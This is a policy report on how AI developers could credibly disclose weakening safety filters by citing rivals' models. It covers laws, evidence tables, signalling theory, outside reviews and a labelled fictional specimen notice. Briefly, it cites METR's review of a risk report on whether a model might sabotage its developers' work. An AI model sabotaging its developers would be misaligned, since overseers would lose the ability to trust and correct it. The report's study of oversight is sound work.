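European rules come closer to requiring a developer to tell someone. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can show that they meet these duties by following its voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories give the AI Office, the regulator within the European Commission, their full safety framework and any update within five business days of confirming it. California allows 30 days but requires publication. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a public summary of its European framework, so the AI Office can see commitments that the public cannot.

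OpenAI also says it will update its report on a model sold in Europe if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". A much weaker filter would probably qualify, because OpenAI accepted the risk partly because of its safeguards. These reports go to the AI Office, so if OpenAI silently lowered its safeguards in Europe, it could breach a duty to inform a regulator, though not a duty to inform the public. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

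The Code gives developers limited room to rely on other companies' models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, shows one exception. The requirement to protect a model's weights from theft does not apply if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. A rival's release can therefore relieve a developer of a safeguard, with no public acknowledgment. This exception is easier to defend than OpenAI's competitor clause, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. It does not cover filters or apply when the two models are equally capable.

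The Code also lets a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. OpenAI cites this provision as a reason it might not need to update a report. A developer can't use the provision by pointing to a reckless rival's model, because the reference model has to be safe.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York and Illinois have followed California in passing laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As announced then, it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Laws built around a developer's own framework probably leave the same gap as SB 53 unless they stop the developer from choosing which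 of its documents counts.

Congress could override all three laws. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law overrides it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* describes two attempts in 2025. In May, congressional leaders considered banning states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and a later proposal would have put a similar override into the annual defence bill. Bonta opposed the later proposal as part of a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general.

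No federal statute appears to have displaced SB 53 by early December 2026, and the Carnegie report treats it as in force. If Congress replaced it with a federal standard that had no rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a developer that quietly weakened its safeguards would mainly face legal risk under consumer-protection law, which was not written to protect the victims of a biological attack.

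## What would make an acknowledgment credible

No American or European law appears to prescribe what an acknowledgment must contain, so readers have to judge it by the evidence the developer supplies. A developer that used OpenAI's competitor clause would be making four claims, even if it published only one sentence. The table lists each claim and the evidence that could support it.

| Claim | Useful evidence | Who can obtain it | What to keep private |
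|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's model has a dangerous capability | Results on tests of dangerous abilities | Anyone with enough computing power if the weights are public; otherwise the rival, or a tester it lets in | Test questions, answers and laboratory methods |
| The rival's safeguards are weaker | The share of dangerous requests that get a useful answer | Anyone with an account, for filters and refusals; only the rival, for monitoring | The requests that got through |
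| The developer's own safeguards remain stronger | The same test on the developer's live products | The developer, or a tester with inside access | The requests that got through, and how the monitoring works |
| Overall risk does not meaningfully rise | Estimates of who could misuse each model, and what skill and money they would need | Nobody directly, though intelligence agencies may know most about the groups involved | Information about particular groups and what they still lack |

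### Checking claims about the rival

A rival's capability is easiest to check when the rival has published its model's weights, because a government testing body or university laboratory can then fine-tune the model and repeat the developer's tests on its own computers.

If the rival offers the model only through its own website, testers have to work through any filters the rival has installed. When the model refuses a question, they can't easily tell whether it is unable to answer or a filter blocked the answer. The rival can also change the model at any time, so testers need dated records to prove anything later.

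Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest to check. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported. A competitor that wanted to cite that model a month earlier would have had to rely on leaks.

An outside body can sometimes see what competitors can't. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence to assess the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public report, according to METR's summary, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The assessment did not cover filters on biology questions,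 but a similar arrangement could let a tester confirm a claim about a rival's model without showing the model to the rival's competitors. It would work only if the rival took part, and a rival careless enough to trigger a competitor clause might well refuse.

The rival's safeguards are harder to judge than its model's abilities, unless the weights are public and users can strip the safeguards out. A tester can send the same 1,000 dangerous requests to two companies' products and count the useful answers. That count leaves out protections that work afterwards, such as staff reviewing and banning suspicious accounts, so the rival may be more careful than it looks. OpenAI's ordinary pre-launch review relies on public evidence of other companies' safeguards, which probably understates them too, because companies keep much of their monitoring secret.

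### Checking claims about the developer

A developer knows more than anyone about its own safeguards, but it can still be wrong about them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters, which the company disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review, the company had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively worsened its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic had announced during those months that its filters were stronger than a rival's, it could have been sincere but wrong about the contractor chats.

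A useful comparison therefore needs both the share of conversations a filter covers and the share of dangerous requests it stops in those conversations. Suppose a filter stops 95 of every 100 dangerous requests it checks but covers only 90% of conversations. If dangerous requests are spread evenly across conversations, it stops about 86 of every 100 overall. A rival's filter that covers every conversation and stops 88 of every 100 is better.

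OpenAI should have much of this information already. Its framework calls for a way to measure how well each selected safeguard works and a level that the safeguard must reach. Outside testing would make the figures more believable, but OpenAI promises it only if suitable testers are available and the company decides that a launch warrants it.

The claim about overall risk is the least certain because it depends on who else can use the rival's model, as in the earlier example of eleven groups, and that changes over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the number of actors who want a dangerous capability and can afford it grows as hardware improves and knowledge spreads. A developer's claim that its own safeguards no longer matter much could therefore be false when a rival releases its model but true a year later, so any estimate needs a date and a range.

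### Successive lowering

Even if all the evidence is sound, each developer can truthfully claim to be more protective than the rival it cites while safeguards weaken sharply across the industry. Suppose developers X, Y and Z have filters that stop 90, 80 and 40 of every 100 dangerous requests, respectively. Y cites Z and weakens its filter to stop only 41. X then cites Y and drops to 42. If each company receives 1,000 dangerous requests, the total that get through rises from 900 to 1,770. Harm might rise by less, because some of the people X and Y used to stop could already have gone to Z.

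OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent jumps this large, but it is weaker against the risk creep described earlier, because each developer would measure any increase from the level left by the previous change.

A fixed baseline date stops this. Suppose the rule counts every increase in risk since 1 January and allows a total of 5%. Once one developer has used up the allowance, the next can't start again from zero. The rule can also restrict developers to citing safeguards that were in place on that date. If Z released its model in March, Y then has no weaker rival to cite, and X can drop only to 81. If Z's model was already available on 1 January, X and Y can still fall to 41, and the date only prevents them from falling further when a new rival arrives at 20.

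An absolute minimum is simpler than counting everyone's increases. If X and Y have promised never to go below 75, Y can drop by at most 5 points and X by at most 15, whatever Z does. A developer can also adopt a minimum alone, whereas counting increases requires it to know about changes that other companies may not have announced.

Under either rule, a developer may have to keep a filter that no longer prevents much harm because everyone it blocks uses Z instead. Somebody also has to keep the test up to date, because a filter that stops 75 of last year's tricks might stop only 50 of this year's.

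### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. "Our safeguards remain stronger than our competitor's" is cheap talk if nobody can check it, since an honest developer and an opportunistic one would both say it. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and listener want similar things. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager (2024) credits a model by Crawford and Sobel with showing that communication can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer. A developer that wants to relax a filter and a public that wants protection from weapons have partly opposed interests, so we should expect the developer's wording to be vague.

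A costly signal is a statement or action that imposes a loss on the sender. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by creating audience costs, which are penalties for backing down in public. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. Fearon concedes that the logic that rules out bluffing doesn't seem to apply in every real case. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) shows that bluffing becomes possible when one action both sinks costs and ties hands, as mobilisation does.

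Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more kinds, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had applied all four to AI by 2023 in its report *Decoding Intentions*. CSET's examples of tying hands include public commitments to test AI models. A developer using a competitor clause could send each kind of signal:

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | What a developer could do |
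|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | Pay an outside laboratory to test both models before the change |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Promise publicly to restore the filter if a named tester rejects its claims |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Commit to paying for outside checks for as long as the weaker filter is in use |
| Reducible | Now, but it can earn the cost back | Deposit money that it recovers if a tester confirms its claims |

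A commitment can separate honest developers from opportunistic ones only if it burdens the opportunistic ones more. A flat fee would not separate them, because the developers with the most to gain would pay it whether or not their claims were true.

A deposit works better than a flat fee. Suppose a developer would gain $30 million by relaxing its filter, but would lose its deposit if an outside tester rejected its claims. The tester rejects 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. With a $50 million deposit, an honest developer expects to lose $5 million, which is less than the gain, so it goes ahead. An opportunistic developer making false claims expects to lose $40 million, so it keeps its filter. Any deposit between $37.5 million and $300 million would deter the opportunistic developer but not the honest one. This depends on the tester rejecting false claims more often than true ones,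 because if it rejected both equally often, the deposit would work like a flat fee.

Quek's experiments provide some support for deposits. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a message more credible only when the costs were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. Quek studied international politics, so the result may not apply to companies. An opportunistic developer also risks more by promising to restore the filter if the tester rejects the claims, because it is more likely to have to give up its gains. But the developer would have to keep that promise, whereas somebody else would already be holding the deposit.

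Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why such commitments can fail when the stakes are very high. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They argue that a penalty that looks large today may be small compared with what a country could gain later, and that intentions change, because new people take over or because power changes the people who have it.

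Developers have both problems. If relaxing a safeguard became worth $300 million instead of $30 million, the deposit in the example would have to exceed $375 million. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments. An official might see a $50 million deposit as a serious sacrifice, while a company with billions in revenue might see it as a fee for permission to relax the safeguard.

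A company's past restraint is limited evidence of what it will do later, because its intentions can change. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic limited access to selected partners. Anthropic presumably gave up a lot of revenue, so the decision was a costly signal that it took the danger seriously. It is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would treat a different safeguard in two years, perhaps under other executives.

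### What a framework could require

Developers could write several requirements into their frameworks that would make an acknowledgment more believable, but all of them have costs.

Thirty days' notice before the change would let a testing body repeat the developer's tests while the stronger filter was still running. The naval treaty of 1936 required three months' notice. An honest developer would lose a month of whatever it hoped to gain, and if the notice were public, rivals would have a month to prepare to lower their own safeguards. The developer could avoid alerting rivals early by giving notice in confidence and announcing the change publicly on the day it took effect.

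A required list of contents would make omissions obvious. The developer would have to name the rival's model, describe its own safeguards before and after the change, and give evidence for each of the four claims. The terms would need agreed meanings too. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that a signal is effective only if the community takes it up with the meaning the sender intended. At present, "adjustment" could mean anything from retuning a filter to switching it off. A rival might sue, however, if the accusation against it turned out to be false. A list can also encourage stock phrases, as it did in British company reports, which is a good reason to ask for numbers.

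The list should also include a statement of absolute risk. A developer could support it with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If a developer can't make that argument, it should have to say so. The drawbacks are that any figure for a rare catastrophe will look more precise than it is, and that the developer's lawyers will worry about candid wording being used in court.

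Approval by a body outside management, such as Anthropic's board and trust, would put the decision before people who gain less from it. Getting approval takes time, and members who rely on management for information may approve whatever management sends them. Their approval would mean more if they read an outside review first.

An expiry date would require the developer to return to its old safeguards unless it published fresh evidence. This would remove much of the profit from opportunistic use. In an earlier example, a weaker filter earned $5 million a month and the announcement cost $50 million. A developer that had to announce again every six months would earn only $30 million each time, less than the cost of the announcement. However, returning to the old filter would annoy customers used to fewer refusals, and people could stop reading the renewals once they became routine.

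The framework could also name the government offices that will receive the evidence, so that someone would be responsible for reading it and could ask questions. After Anthropic had a security incident of its own in 2026, U.S. Rep. Casar's office sent a follow-up letter that repeated a question the company's first reply had not answered and asked whether Anthropic would hold back training runs as OpenAI had.

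CNAS, a Washington think tank, expects voluntary information-sharing between developers and the federal government to prove insufficient as transparency becomes more expensive (CNAS 2025). It wants Congress to require companies to disclose certain severe risks to the government, particularly those from models they use internally (CNAS 2026). Naming recipients creates a risk of its own, because evidence about weapons could leak from each additional office that holds it.

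If a developer lowers a safeguard without announcing it, none of this helps unless staff speak up. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not work under that officer. It updates the board on these reports every quarter. Since early 2026, staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach, according to Anthropic's log of policy updates.

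It would be better to protect staff who report any unannounced weakening of a safeguard, not only those who report a breach of the policy, because the policy may permit the change. The company would then have to investigate some mistaken reports, since engineers often adjust filters and many of the adjustments are harmless.

If a developer were willing to adopt only a few of these measures, an expiry date, a list of contents and wider protection for staff would probably bring the most benefit for the effort, because none of them needs a new institution. Outside review is more expensive, but without it readers have to trust the developer's own figures.

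### Anthropic's outside reviews

Anthropic has the most detailed rules on outside review. It must obtain a review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the CEO, the board or the trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted.

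Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. They receive the report with only the redactions Anthropic legally needs. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers have to protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

These rules would not require a review if Anthropic relaxed a biology filter. A model could be very dangerous in the hands of someone building a weapon but unable to automate AI research, in which case Anthropic could redact most of the report without triggering a review. Relying on marginal risk doesn't trigger one either. Even for a highly capable model, Anthropic can avoid a mandatory review by publishing a nearly complete report, though even a complete report can be wrong.

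Anthropic also judges for itself whether a model is highly capable, and that judgment is getting harder. According to rud.is, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low in its August Risk Report, but with less confidence, because the models had become too capable for its best tests. thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not used its power to request a review of the August report.

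The board and the trust could also approve a marginal-risk argument before the reviewer comments on it, because the reviewer receives the report within a week of when they do and then has 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the two bodies decide and may require this later.

METR has carried out reviews that Anthropic's current rules would not have required, because Anthropic had concluded that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross its threshold for automated research. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read an unredacted report on whether the model might sabotage its developers' work. It concluded that publishing the five passages redacted from the public version would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released part of one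 passage with little harm. This gave readers some reason to believe that Anthropic was not using the redactions to hide bad news.

The other review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was more critical. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most reassuring answer available was that the chance was below 50%, so an employee who put it at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

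Anthropic reported in its Risk Report that none of the 16 people it asked believed the model met the threshold. Five of them had first given a different answer, and Anthropic had followed up with them to clarify. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected to the published wording and expected Anthropic to correct it. Readers could not have found this error themselves.

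The review also had two weaknesses that would matter for an acknowledgment. First, METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the evidence that it left out of the report entirely. Omissions do not count as redactions, so a developer could leave an awkward test result unmentioned. Second, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the whole review, because the two organisations were still piloting the process. It did not use the veto, and METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions. Anthropic's current rules for mandatory reviews do not appear to allow a general veto.

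METR began that review on 6 March 2026 and published it nine weeks later, on 8 May. If a developer relaxed a filter on the day a similar review began, the public could go two months without the stronger filter before learning whether the reviewer accepted the developer's reasons. A developer that wants people to believe its acknowledgment should therefore have the review finished before it makes the change.

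### A specimen acknowledgment

The following notice is the report's own illustration. No developer has published it, and the companies, offices, dates and figures are imaginary.

> **Alder AI: notice of a lowered safeguard, 1 June 2027.** On 1 July we will relax the biology filter on our model Alder 5. In our standard test, the new filter stops 88 of every 100 dangerous requests, down from 95, and it will still cover 99.8% of conversations. We are not changing our account monitoring or identity checks, and we will not let the filter fall below 85, whatever our competitors do. We are making this change because Birch Labs published the weights of its model Birch 3 on 3 May. We expect to earn about $3 million a month from it, mostly by keeping customers whose harmless questions we now block. Our case rests on four claims. (1) Birch 3 can help a novice make a known biological weapon. The Office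 of AI Testing repeated our tests and agrees. (2) Users can remove all of Birch 3's safeguards in about two hours, which the Office also confirmed. (3) Our safeguards remain stronger. Fenwick Laboratory tested the new filter on our live service and measured 87, against our 88. (4) We estimate that the change will raise the overall risk of a biological attack by between 1% and 6%. This is our least certain claim, because we do not know how many people can run Birch 3. Including every change that any developer has announced since 1 January, the total increase is between 3% and 9%, and our limit is 10%. We cannot show that the absolute risk from Alder 5 is low. Our best estimate is a 1 in 2,000 chance each year that someone uses it in an attack that kills thousands of people, but the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Our board approved the change by six votes to one after reading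 Fenwick's full review, which Fenwick is publishing today without our editing it. The dissenting director wanted us to wait for better evidence on who can run Birch 3. The old filter will return on 1 January 2028 unless we publish new evidence and the board votes again, or within 14 days if the Office or Fenwick withdraws its support for any of the first three claims. We have withheld our test questions, the requests that got past either company's safeguards, and information about particular groups, but the Office and Fenwick have all of it. We have left out no test result that weakens our case. Anyone who works for us may tell the Office or our board about a weakened safeguard that we have not announced, and we will not punish them for it, even if they are mistaken.
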